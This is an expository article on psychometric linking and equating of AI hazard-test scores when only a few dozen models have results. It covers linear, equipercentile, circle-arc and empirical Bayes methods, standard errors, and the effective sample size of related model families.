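# Linking AI test results when only a few dozen models have taken the tests

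## What linking is, and what changes when the examinees are AI models

Linking translates scores on one test into scores on another. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational testing, developed it so that a college could compare applicants who had taken different admissions exams, and so that a score on this year's edition of an exam would mean the same as that score on last year's. AI developers have a similar need with hazard tests, which measure how much a model could help someone do things like mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Suppose one developer reports that its newest model scores 70 percent on one set of hazard tasks, and another reports that its own model scores 60 percent on a different set. From the percentages alone, a reader can't tell whether the first model is more dangerous or its tasks were easier, in which case the two models could be equally dangerous.

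### The linking function

Holland, in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, defines a link between two tests as a transformation from a score on one to a score on the other. The rule that does the transforming is the linking function. A simple one matches averages and spreads:

linked score on Y = mean of Y + (standard deviation of Y ÷ standard deviation of X) × (score on X − mean of X)

An examinee one standard deviation above the average on X thus gets the score one standard deviation above the average on Y. In 1914 the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. He was objecting to a proposal to make two handwriting scales comparable by multiplying the scores on each by a constant to make the mean 50, which he showed could give absurd results. A more flexible rule, the equipercentile function, pairs each score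 on X with the score on Y that has the same percentile rank.

In an invented example, thirty AI models have taken two hazard tests, X and Y, both scored in percent. The scores of these common models are used to link the tests. They average 50 on X and 40 on Y, have a standard deviation of 15 points on each test, and correlate at 0.9. A score of 70 on X then links to 40 + (15 ÷ 15) × (70 − 50) = 60 on Y. If the link is sound, one developer's result of 70 on X agrees with another's result of 60 on Y.

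The linking formula does not include the correlation between the tests, so it gives a result even when the link is unsound. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that an analyst could align two lists of independent random numbers in the same way and get a result that predicts nothing. Mislevy (1992) cautioned in *Linking Educational Assessments* against the belief that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) suggests an analogy with temperature. One formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit for every object because both scales measure the same quantity. Two tests seldom measure exactly the same quantity, and the uses of a linked score depend on how closely the two quantities match.

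### From equating down to moderation

Equating is the strictest kind of linking. It connects two versions of one test and, if it succeeds, makes their scores interchangeable for any purpose. Moses gives six requirements. The two versions must measure the same construct (the ability or property under test), be given under the same conditions, and have equal and high reliability (consistency of scores over repeated measurement). Examinees should have no reason to prefer one version to the other. The function that converts scores should be the same whichever group of examinees supplies the data, which psychometricians call population invariance. It must also work in reverse, so if it converts 70 on version X to 60 on version Y, it must convert 60 on Y back to 70 on X. Moses treats these requirements as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

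An AI developer would want an equating after replacing the leaked questions in a hazard test with new ones. Here the requirement of equal conditions is easy to break. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, a model's score on the programming test BigCodeBench changes with the prompt format even when the items stay the same. In tests of agents, which act over many steps, the examinee is the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and handles its errors, so changing the scaffold changes the examinee.

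Calibration puts tests of the same construct on one scale when they differ in difficulty or reliability. Usually one test is a short form of the other. For example, a developer might run 40 hazard tasks at each stage of training and the full 400 before release, so that readers can follow progress on a single scale. But as Holland observes, putting the short form on the long form's scale does not make it more reliable, so the scores are not interchangeable. A model whose true score is just above a danger threshold is more likely to score below it on the noisier short form, and a developer allowed to choose the form could exploit this.

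A concordance is a table that matches scores on tests of similar but not identical constructs. The best-known one links the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admissions exams. Admissions officers can use it to set comparable cut-offs, but only for applicants like those whose scores went into the table. In one version, mathematics made up 25 percent of the ACT score and 50 percent of the SAT score, and Moses reports that, largely for this reason, the table came out differently for women and men. A concordance between two hazard tests could likewise differ between groups of models if one test gave more weight to finding software flaws and the other to exploiting them, since models will differ in which of these they do better.

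Projection uses regression to predict one score from the other, rather than matching scores. It uses the linear formula above with the slope multiplied by the correlation, so 70 on X predicts 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 58 on Y rather than 60. The prediction is lower because a model with a high score on X probably owes part of it to luck or to strengths that Y does not measure. The formula works in only one direction, since 58 on Y predicts 50 + 0.9 × 18, or about 66, on X, not the original 70. The tests can measure different constructs with different reliability, though the predictions are then poorer. Projection requires examinees who took both tests, and its predictions are less likely to be accurate for examinees unlike them.

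Statistical moderation aligns the distributions of separate sets of scores, usually through an external test that everybody took. Holland describes a school district where schools set their own exams and the district uses a common exam to put the results on one scale. Two developers could do the same by running a public benchmark alongside their private hazard tests. The scores would then be roughly comparable for examinees like those in the data. The alignment improves as the external test relates more strongly to the tests it links, but Holland thinks little else can be said about it in general.

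In social moderation, human judges replace the external test. They apply shared standards to examples of performance and decide which results on the two tests deserve the same rating. English examination boards have used a form of moderation to keep their grades comparable. The method assumes that the judges understand the standard in the same way and apply it consistently. It permits comparison against that standard (for instance, "could give real help to a novice") without an exact conversion of points.

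The main frameworks classify links differently. Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993) distinguishes equating, calibration, statistical moderation, prediction and social moderation, but has no separate type for concordance. Holland and Dorans's 2006 framework, which Kolen judged the most up to date, sorts links by purpose into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Scale aligning includes concordance, calibration and what Mislevy and Linn called statistical moderation, which Holland and Dorans call anchor scaling. The framework has no category for social moderation.

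The word "calibration" causes the most confusion. Linn used it for linking tests that measure the same construct but differ in reliability or difficulty. Holland and Dorans use it only when the tests differ in reliability. When tests differ in difficulty because they are meant for different school grades, they call the linking "vertical scaling". Other psychometricians use "calibration" to mean fitting a particular kind of statistical model. Moses avoids the word because of this ambiguity. Linn's broad sense is the most convenient for AI tests, which can easily differ in both length and difficulty.

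### Who takes which test

Scores depend on the test's difficulty and the examinees' ability, and a link has to separate the two. Testing programmes have three basic designs for collecting data that make this possible.

In the single-group design the same examinees take both tests, so a difference in ability cannot explain a difference in scores. The US Army used this design in the First World War. Its Alpha intelligence test was for recruits who could read and write English, and its Beta test was for those who could not. The Army gave both to a special sample of personnel to put the results on a common seven-point scale. Moses notes that this design can produce accurate statistics from relatively small samples. With people, however, fatigue and practice can affect scores on the second test, so careful testers have half the sample start with X and the other half with Y.

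In the equivalent-groups design, testers split a large population at random, often by handing out X and Y alternately, and each examinee takes only one test. This avoids fatigue but needs more examinees for the same precision, because one group may by chance be more able than the other.

The anchor design allows the groups to differ in ability. One group takes X, the other takes Y, and both answer a common set of items, the anchor. Their results on the anchor show how far the groups differ, and the analyst can then attribute the rest of the gap between their X and Y scores to the difficulty of the tests. The SAT used versions of this design from 1941 until its redesign in 2016. Because neither group takes the other's test, the analyst has to assume that some feature of the relation between anchor and test is the same in both groups.

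Links between AI tests mostly use the single-group design, in which the same models take both tests. The problems that lead educators to use the other two designs hardly arise, because a model with fixed weights does not tire and carries nothing over from X to Y unless the tester gives it a memory. Randomly splitting 30 models into two groups of 15 would lose the pairing of scores, and one exceptional model could skew the comparison. The anchor design becomes useful when developers will not share their tests or their unreleased models, since each developer can still run the same public benchmark. An anchor can also be a set of models, rather than the repeated items a school exam would use. For example, a tester can run the same five models on every new edition of a test.

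### Item response theory

The calculations so far use total scores. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the single right and wrong answers, and estimates the ability of the examinees and the difficulty of the items together. In its simplest form, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, each examinee has one number, the ability θ, and each item has one number, the difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

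P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals θ − b, so both numbers are measured in logits, short for "log-odds units". An examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. If the examinee's ability is one logit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is two logits higher, 88 percent.

Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so an analyst could add 10 to every ability and every difficulty without changing any prediction. Separate analyses of X and Y therefore give two scales with unrelated zero points, and linking them requires models that took both tests or items that appear in both. The analyst can then estimate a model's ability from its score on X and use that estimate to calculate its expected score on Y. The method assumes that one ability accounts for performance on all the items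 and that an item's difficulty is the same for every examinee. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that interactive tests may violate the second assumption, because the difficulty of a later step depends on what the model did earlier.

### How AI models differ from students

The SAT–ACT concordance that Dorans and colleagues published in 1997 used data from more than 100,000 students who had taken both exams, by Holland's account. The 84 benchmarks in Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory generally have far fewer examinees. CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, has results for 8 models. Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard, has 19 models and 1,792 items, and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro has 48 models and 12,257 items. A few public leaderboards list more than a thousand models, but one of the largest, for Korean, has only 9 tasks. For WMDP, whose 3,668 questions test hazardous knowledge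 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the inventory includes the questions but no results by model.

An AI tester has many items and few examinees, the reverse of a school tester's situation. An estimate of one model's ability may use thousands of answers, but an estimate of one item's difficulty uses only a few dozen, so the error in a linked score comes largely from the shortage of models.

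The models are also related to one another. Developers build new models from old ones, train them on overlapping data, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Thirty models from five developers may therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of unrelated models. Statisticians call that smaller number the effective sample size.

The models are not a random sample, either. Moses defines the standard error of an equating by the variation among random samples of test takers from a population, and it is not clear what the population of AI models would be. In practice, the sample is whichever models developers released and someone paid to test. The missing results also follow a pattern. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that adds problems over time, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but Stanford AIMS Lab finds that only 88.8 percent of the model-by-problem table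 is filled, because older models took earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The models that took the full set are newer and tend to be more capable.

Next year's applicants taking an admissions exam can also be expected to look much like this year's, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, often with models that outscore most of those used to build an existing link. The results readers most want to translate are usually those of the new models. Whether the old link holds for these models is a question of population invariance, and data from 30 older models cannot guarantee that it does.

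Retesting is the one point on which AI testers are better off. For the price of the computing, a model can take the same exam fifty times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which a student cannot do, and averaging over the runs removes much of the luck in any one of them. CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, already averages over ten answers per problem. Once a developer withdraws a model from service, however, outsiders can no longer give it a new test, so it cannot serve as a common model for any later edition. Repeated runs also do not add examinees, so 30 models that take X and Y a hundred times each are still 30 common models.

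## How many models a link needs, and how many independent ones there are

The link in the running example is based on thirty models. A different thirty would have given slightly different averages and spreads, and so a slightly different value for every linked score. The standard error of linking is the typical size of that variation in a linked score. When the same examinees take both tests and the scores follow a bell curve, a short formula gives the standard error, and we can use it to work out how many models a link needs.

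### The standard error of a linear link

A linear link requires estimates of four numbers: the mean and the standard deviation of each test. Errors in the means move the whole line up or down. The sampling variance of a mean is the variance of the scores divided by the number of models, N. If the errors in the two means were unrelated, each mean would add σ_Y² ÷ N to the variance of the linked score, where σ_Y is the standard deviation on Y. But because the same models took both tests, a sample that happens to contain strong models raises both means, and most of the error cancels, since the link depends only on how the two means compare. If the scores on the two tests correlate at ρ, the means together contribute 2(1 − ρ)σ_Y² ÷ N.

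Errors in the standard deviations tilt the line. They do no harm at the average score, and more harm the further a score lies from it. If z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, they contribute (1 − ρ²)z²σ_Y² ÷ N, again after some cancelling. The two parts add up to

SE² = σ_Y² (1 − ρ)[2 + (1 + ρ)z²] ÷ N

*Standard Errors of Linear Equating for the Single-Group Design* (Zeng, 1991) derives this formula and traces it to 1950 work by the psychometrician Frederic Lord.

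In the running example, σ_Y is 15 and ρ is 0.9. Suppose a new model scores 80 on X, which is two standard deviations above the average and which the link converts to 70 on Y. The best of thirty models drawn from a bell curve would on average score about this far above the mean, so frontier models can be expected to score this high or higher. The squared standard error is 225 × 0.1 × 9.6 ÷ 30 = 7.2, so the standard error is 2.7 points. The table gives the standard error for other scores and numbers of models.

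| Common models | Score of 50 on X (the average) | Score of 70 on X | Score of 80 on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that would score 75 or more on Y. With 3,000 common models, a linked score of 70 would be safely below 75. With 30, the 95 percent interval runs from about 65 to 75, so it just reaches the threshold. With seven, it runs from 59 to 81, and the link is little help in deciding whether the model needs the safeguards.

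The first row is ordinary in education. *A Note on Sample Size for Alternative Random Groups* (2022) uses 3,000 examinees per test form in a worked example. Equating all the forms there takes 21,000 people in the most efficient design and 81,000 in the least efficient. Wang, Zhang and You (2020), in *A Comparison of IRT Observed Score Kernel Equating and Several Equating Methods*, treat 500 examinees as a small sample and 2,500 as a large one. The running example would need 216 common models to reduce the error at a score of 80 to one point, and 54 to reduce it to two points. Psychometricians have equating methods for small samples, but these rely on extra assumptions.

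The formula is an approximation for samples as small as 30 or 7. Zeng checked it by simulation only with 100 and 500 examinees. With 100 examinees and nearly symmetric scores, it came closer to the true error than a more general formula that does not assume a bell curve. The general formula requires skewness and similar features, which are hard to estimate well from small samples. The simple formula did worse when most examinees scored high and a tail scored low. It then understated the error for low scores and overstated it for high ones. On a hard hazard test, the skew would probably run the other way, with most models near the bottom and a few far ahead. By symmetry, the formula would then understate the error for the top models, which matter most.

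Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint from August, makes a similar calculation for links between real AI tests. One link joins two versions of a test suite from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Costa fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the seven systems with results on both versions, and the 95 percent interval for its slope ran from 1.02 to 1.39. With so few systems, the slope must differ from 1 by about 25 percent for an analyst to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 systems. For a link between the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which now uses six systems, it would take about 23. Both figures assume that the added systems would be as noisy and as spread out as the present ones. The running example has noisier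 data, so even with 30 models its slope has a standard error of 0.08, and a 10 percent difference would usually go unnoticed.

### What common models save

Without common models the errors would be much larger. If one random group takes X and another takes Y, nothing cancels, because a strong group on X says nothing about the group on Y. Dropping the terms for shared examinees from Zeng's derivation leaves

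SE² = σ_Y² (1/N_X + 1/N_Y)(1 + z²/2)

where N_X and N_Y are the sizes of the two groups. Educational testers often accept this price. As Jewsbury (2019), in *Error Variance in Common Population Linking Bridge Studies*, explains, a testing programme that changes its test or the way it gives it will commonly run a "bridge study", in which randomly equivalent samples take the old and the new version and a linear transformation joins the two scales. Such programmes have enough students to make the error small.

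If an AI tester split 30 models into two groups of 15 and each group took a different test, the standard error at a score of 80 would be 9.5 points, compared with 2.7 if all 30 models took both tests. To reach 2.7 points with separate groups, the tester would need about 188 models for each test, or 375 in all.

Giving both tests to the same models reduces error more for average models than for frontier ones. With a correlation of 0.9, it cuts the variance from the means to a tenth, but the variance from the standard deviations only to about a fifth. At a score of 80, errors in the standard deviations account for 5.7 of the total squared error of 7.2. Most of the uncertainty about a frontier model's linked score therefore comes from the slope of the line, which a few models at the extremes largely determine.

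The saving also depends on how strongly scores on the two tests correlate. If the correlation between X and Y were 0.7 rather than 0.9, the error with 30 common models would be 4.4 points. Longer tests can raise the correlation by reducing the random error in each score, but they don't increase the number of models.

### Counting related models

Both formulas treat the N models as independent draws, but many AI models are closely related. A results table may also list one model several times, with different scaffolds or at different reasoning settings, which control how much computing the model uses before it answers. In Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory, the 18 rows for JailbreakBench, a test of whether attackers can get a model to produce harmful output, come from only four models and five methods of attack. The 134 rows for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, are combinations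 of a model and a scaffold.

Related models are a problem for a link when something they share puts them all off the line on the same side. Being strong on both tests doesn't do this, but a difference in training can. Suppose a developer trains its five models heavily on writing exploits, Y gives exploits more weight than X does, and all five score six points higher on Y than the link predicts. The analysis then counts the effect of one developer's training five times.

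The relevant quantity is therefore the correlation, within a family, of the models' deviations from the link. In the running example these deviations have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. At the average score the standard error of linking is simply 6.7 ÷ √30, or 1.2 points, the usual error of an average of 30 numbers. If the models come in families of m, and r is the correlation between the deviations of two models from the same family, the effective sample size is

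N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same correction for clustered samples, such as pupils from the same classes. Every model counts in full if r is 0, and each family counts as one model if r is 1. For six families of five with r = 0.5, the 30 models count as 30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10, and the standard error at a score of 80 rises from 2.7 to about 4.6 points. With r = 0.1, they count as 21 and the standard error is 3.2 points.

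This formula needs the correlation between models' deviations from the link, not between their scores. Related models may have very similar scores because they are about equally capable, and still scatter independently around the link. Using the correlation of scores in that case would throw away good information.

The estimated error of 4.6 points is slightly too high. The correction is exact for the height of the line, but for the tilt it assumes that models in the same family have similar overall levels. If each family included weak and strong models, so that their levels correlated at only 0.5, the error would be about 4 points.

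Testing more models from the same families helps very little. Doubling each family to ten, for 60 models in all, raises the effective sample size only from 10 to 10.9. With six families and r = 0.5, it can never exceed 12, however many models the tester adds to each family. Adding one model from a seventh, unrelated developer would raise it more than adding those 30 models does.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

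There is good evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. It is harder to say what this implies for r, because the studies look at answers to single questions rather than deviations from a link between two tests.

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

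Only the part of this agreement that comes from extra similarity within families raises r and damages a link. If nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the question is hard, and the link already allows for that through the difficulty of the test. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra similarity with a regression that controlled for accuracy and other features. Two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on HELM, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated the match between résumé and job in 1,800 pairs, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

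These effects are modest, but they don't show that r is small, because a total score combines hundreds or thousands of questions. Over that many questions, random quirks average out, while a family's slight tendency to do better on one kind of question adds up. Averages also hide how similar closely related models can be. Two Llama models from Meta, one a vision model based on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both missed.

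Developer labels can also miss a relation between models. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, which were about 22 percent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, and an analyst who sorted models by company would have counted them as independent. Grouping models by their answers may be safer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) did this for 37 models on MMLU-Pro, building a family tree from their shared errors. This method doesn't require knowing how the models were trained, but it does require their answers to individual questions, which developers may not want to release for hazard tests.

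The overlap seems to be greater among more capable models. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, over twice the effect of a shared company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this more carefully. Two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so they measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, as a share of the maximum possible. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band, so that companies building new models from their old ones could not explain the result. Similarity still rose strongly with capability. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, which was stronger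 among models trained to follow instructions. The comparison can't rule out that some developers trained their models on the output of other developers' models, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

If the trend has continued, sorting by developer will overstate the number of independent models at the top of the scale, where the error is already largest. Suppose the five best models in the running example all lie above the line on Y. If they come from five developers, the analyst may count them as five separate signs that the line should be steeper, but if the models share training data or methods, they may amount to closer to one sign.

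*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations between models predicting future events. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. With an average correlation of 0.77, the formula above makes three forecasters count as 1.2 independent ones. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, at which three people would count as roughly two, though those figures come from earlier work with other questions. Some of the correlation among the models must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so 0.77 is not a suitable value of r for a link between two hazard tests.

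*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) sorted 148 frontier models by the first part of their names and got 96 families. Keeping only the best model in each family lowered its estimate of how many separate dimensions the benchmark scores span from 4.80 to 4.33, which suggests that related models can affect statistics other than the effective sample size. For a link, 96 is probably far too high a count of independent families, because names don't reveal shared data or distillation (training one model on another's output), and one developer can use several names.

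A tester with both sets of scores can estimate r directly by fitting the link and checking whether deviations are more alike within families than between them. With six families, the estimate will be rough. The analyst can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the existing models, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the link each time to see how much it varies. With 500 people taking a professional licensing exam, Zeng found that the bootstrap agreed to two decimal places with the formula that does not assume a bell curve. For AI models, the analyst should draw whole families at a time, since drawing single models would again treat siblings as independent. But the bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of data. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports an estimate of 4.74 from 19 models on the benchmark LiveBench, above the top of its bootstrap interval of 3.10 to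 4.60, and attributes this to the small sample.

### A census or a sample

One could object that none of this applies. A standard error describes how far a sample may differ from the population it came from, and a tester who has run every frontier model has tested the whole population. Kolen and Brennan (2004) accept in *Standard Errors of Equating*, a chapter of the standard textbook on equating, that there would be no random equating error with data from the whole population. On this view, the 30 models are the population, the link describes them exactly, and the figure of 2.7 points is irrelevant.

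A link between two tests needs a standard error even if it is based on all 30 models that have taken both, unless it is only meant to describe those 30. Their scores on both tests are already known, so people use the link for models that have taken only one. The 30 can inform a prediction about a new model only if we assume that the same process, the way developers currently build models, produced all of them. That process could have produced a somewhat different 30, and the standard error describes how much the link would then have changed.

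In an intermediate case, 40 frontier models exist, 30 of them have taken both tests, and the link is meant only for those 40. If the 30 were selected at random, the usual correction for a finite population would cut the standard error roughly in half, to about 1.4 points. A regulator comparing this year's released models might reasonably use the smaller figure, but a developer deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards should not, because that model is not one of the 40.

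The analyst therefore has to say which models the link is for. *Notes on Comparable Scales for Test Scores* (Lord, 1950) defines scales as comparable only "with respect to a certain group of testees". Treating models as draws from a process also has a weakness, since developers keep changing how they build them. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which models exist, but it assumes the process stays the same. If the process changes, the link can be off by more.

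The 2.7 points measure only the error in the line's position. Even if the line were known perfectly, individual models would still deviate from it. In the running example they deviate by 6.7 points, so a new model with a linked score of 70 could easily score 63 or 77 if someone gave it the test.

### Which models end up with both scores

Even a tester who is clear about the population can only use the models that have both results, and that group can be very one-sided, as it is in Costa's preprint. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed (available only through the developer) and 35 open-weight (free to download). One aim was to relate the computing power used in training to METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. Training compute is not a test,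 but the problem is the same as with a link, because only systems with both figures can be used to relate the two.

An estimate of training compute was available for 43 of the 62 systems, and a time horizon for 26. Only seven had both, all of them closed systems released before 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Among the closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and no closed system released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

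The exact counts depend on which systems Costa chose. The 62 are a curated sample, picked partly because they had the records the analysis needed, and Costa lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The pattern is harder to attribute to the selection, because it follows from what developers disclose and which models METR chooses to test.

The same could easily happen with hazard tests. Developers may run their private tests only on their own models, outside testers may concentrate on the best-known closed models, and open-weight models may get only the public benchmarks. The models with both scores would then all be of a particular kind, and adding more like them would shrink the standard error without correcting the selection bias. With seventy closed systems instead of Costa's seven, the estimated relation for closed systems would be much more precise, but there would still be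 no data on whether it holds for open-weight ones.

Scores can also depend on one another because they come from the same testers. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's records, 52 came from a single METR programme. Costa calculates an effective number of sources by dividing 1 by the sum of each source's squared share of the results, which gives 1.85 for the 16 sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52 results, but it would not show up in the standard error, which only describes variation among models.

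## Equating two versions of a test through a handful of models

A developer that finds its hazard questions on the internet has to replace them, and wants a score on the new version to mean what it meant on the old one. In the running example, the thirty models average 50 on the old version, X, and 40 on the new version, Y, so Y is 10 points harder for them. The developer could estimate the whole curve that relates the two sets of scores if it had thousands of examinees, but with thirty models, or seven, it has to assume part of the curve. Small-sample methods differ mainly in how much they assume.

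### The methods and their assumptions

The identity link makes no adjustment, so 80 on X counts as 80 on Y. It has no sampling error because it uses no data, but it is right only if the two versions are equally hard at every score.

The mean link subtracts the 10-point difference from every score, so 80 becomes 70. It assumes that Y is harder by the same number of points for weak and strong models. It uses only the two averages, so its standard error is the same at every score, 1.2 points with thirty models and 2.5 with seven.

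The linear link also matches the standard deviations, which raises the standard error at a score of 80 to 2.7 points with thirty models and 5.6 with seven. In the example the standard deviations are equal, so the mean and linear links agree. If the true standard deviation on Y were 16.5 rather than 15, the correct Y score for 80 would be 73, and the mean link would be 3 points too low. With thirty models, the mean link's typical error, including both this bias and random error, would be 3.3 points, slightly worse than the linear link's 3.0. With seven models, it would be 4.0 points against the linear link's 6.1, so an analyst would do better to assume equal standard deviations, even though they differ, than to estimate them.

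The relation between a harder and an easier version is often curved, because both have the same lowest and highest possible scores. Livingston and Kim (2008), in *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, proposed fixing the two ends of the curve in advance and estimating only a point in the middle. In the example, the ends are 0 and 100 on both versions, and the middle point is 50 on X and 40 on Y. Y is therefore 10 points below X at the middle and equal to it at the ends. When these three differences are plotted against the score on X, a circle through them has a radius of 130. At 80 on X, the circle puts Y 6.5 points lower, so 80 links to 73.5. The random error is smaller at 80 than at the middle in the same proportion, at 0.8 points with thirty models and 1.6 with seven.

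Much of this precision comes from assuming that a perfect score on X corresponds to a perfect score on Y. If Y contains a few tasks harder than anything in X, a model that solves all of X will not solve all of Y, but the circle arc still converts 100 to 100 with a standard error of zero. The assumption most affects the highest scores, where there are the fewest models to check it.

The synthetic function is a weighted average of the identity and an estimated link. With equal weights on the identity and the linear link, a score of 80 becomes 75, and the standard error is half that of the linear link.

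| Method | 80 on X links to | Standard error with 30 models | Standard error with 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 70 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Linear | 70 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Circle arc | 73.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Synthetic (half identity, half linear) | 75 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

These standard errors don't include bias from wrong assumptions, which is why the identity has the smallest one. All the methods except the linear link reduce random error by assuming that the versions are close to parallel in some respect, and their results are biased to the extent that the versions are not.

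Nominal weights mean equating is for the anchor design, where the two groups of models share only some common tasks. Conventional linear methods use the data to estimate how many points on the full test correspond to one point on the common tasks. The nominal weights method uses the ratio of the task counts instead. Suppose versions X and Y each have 100 tasks, 20 of them common to both. One developer's models average 50 on X and solve 12 of the common tasks, and another's average 40 on Y and solve 11. A lead of one task in 20 corresponds to five in 100, so the first developer's models would have averaged about 45 on Y. Y is therefore 5 points harder than X, and 70 on X links to 65 on Y. The method assumes that the common tasks are representative of the whole test. If they were all easy tasks that nearly every model solves, they would understate the difference between the groups.

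An analyst can also use results from linking earlier versions of the test. *Small-Sample Equating With Prior Information* (Livingston and Lewis, 2009) proposes an empirical Bayes method, which treats the current link as one draw from a larger collection of links. At each score, it averages the current result with the typical result of the earlier links and gives more weight to whichever varies less. Suppose a developer has replaced its test's tasks several times, and the new versions were on average 4 points harder, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The latest version appears to be 10 points harder, based on seven models, with a standard error of 2.5. The current result gets a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 6.25), or 0.8, and the combined estimate is 8.8 points. If thirty models had shown the same 10-point difference, the standard error would be smaller and the combined estimate would be 9.7.

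This works well only if the latest replacement resembles the earlier ones. If the earlier differences had a standard deviation of 1 point, the seven models would get a weight of only 0.13 and the combined estimate would be 4.8 points. Giving the models so little weight would be a serious mistake if the developer had deliberately written harder tasks this time. Few AI tests have gone through enough versions to show how much the difficulty usually changes.

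### Trials with real examinees

Researchers can test these methods with data from an exam that thousands of people took. They treat the link computed from the full group as correct, draw many small samples from that group, and measure how far each method's results are from the full-group link. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that produces the GRE, has run several such trials.

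Kim and Livingston (2009), in *Methods of Linking With Small Samples in a Common-Item Design*, compared equating methods on four exams of more than 100 items each. The samples taking the new version had 100, 50, 25 or 10 people, and those taking the old version were three times as large. Across 1,000 repetitions, circle-arc equating was the most accurate overall of the methods compared, including linear and equipercentile equating, and it did especially well in the upper half of the scale. Mean equating through the common items was the most accurate for low scores.

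Livingston and Kim (2010), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups*, repeated the exercise without common items. They split exams with at least 9,000 takers into six pairs of shorter versions and gave each version to a random sample of 50, 100, 200 or 400 people. The circle arc was the most accurate method at every sample size, and its advantage was again mainly in the upper half of the scores.

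Frontier models usually score in the upper half, so these results favour the circle arc for AI tests. But two features of the trials probably make it look better than it is. In the trial with random groups, both versions of each pair came from a single exam, so it is plausible that the best possible scores correspond. The versions also went to different people, which makes a linear link much noisier than when the same models take both.

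The synthetic function has a weaker record. Kim, von Davier and Haberman suggested in *An Alternative to Equating With Small Samples* (2006) that it might be better than linear equating when samples are neither large nor representative. They then tested it in *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Synthetic Linking Function on Small Sample Equating* (2007), using real data from a professional licensing exam and samples of 19 to 70 people. Neither the synthetic function nor the identity did as well as mean equating and three linear methods. The versions of the exam differed markedly in difficulty, so giving any weight to the identity biased the converted scores. They concluded that the synthetic function cannot make up for a poor data collection design.

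For fewer than 20 examinees, Goodman, Dallas and Fan compared nine methods in a simulation and favoured nominal weights combined with either the mean or the circle-arc method.

*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 69 methods on 1,000 real British and international exams with samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per version. With 100 candidates or fewer, Rasch models and the authors' own odds-transform equating gave the best results. At least one other method consistently beat leaving scores unadjusted (the identity). The better methods often performed similarly, so choosing the second best usually makes little difference. However, even the smallest samples were larger than the number of models behind most AI links.

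### When to adjust

Kolen and Brennan discuss a simple policy of setting a minimum sample size and using the identity for anything smaller. The licensing trial shows the weakness of that policy, since the identity did badly even with samples of only 19 to 70 people. The decision to use the identity should depend on the difference in difficulty between the two versions as well as on the number of examinees.

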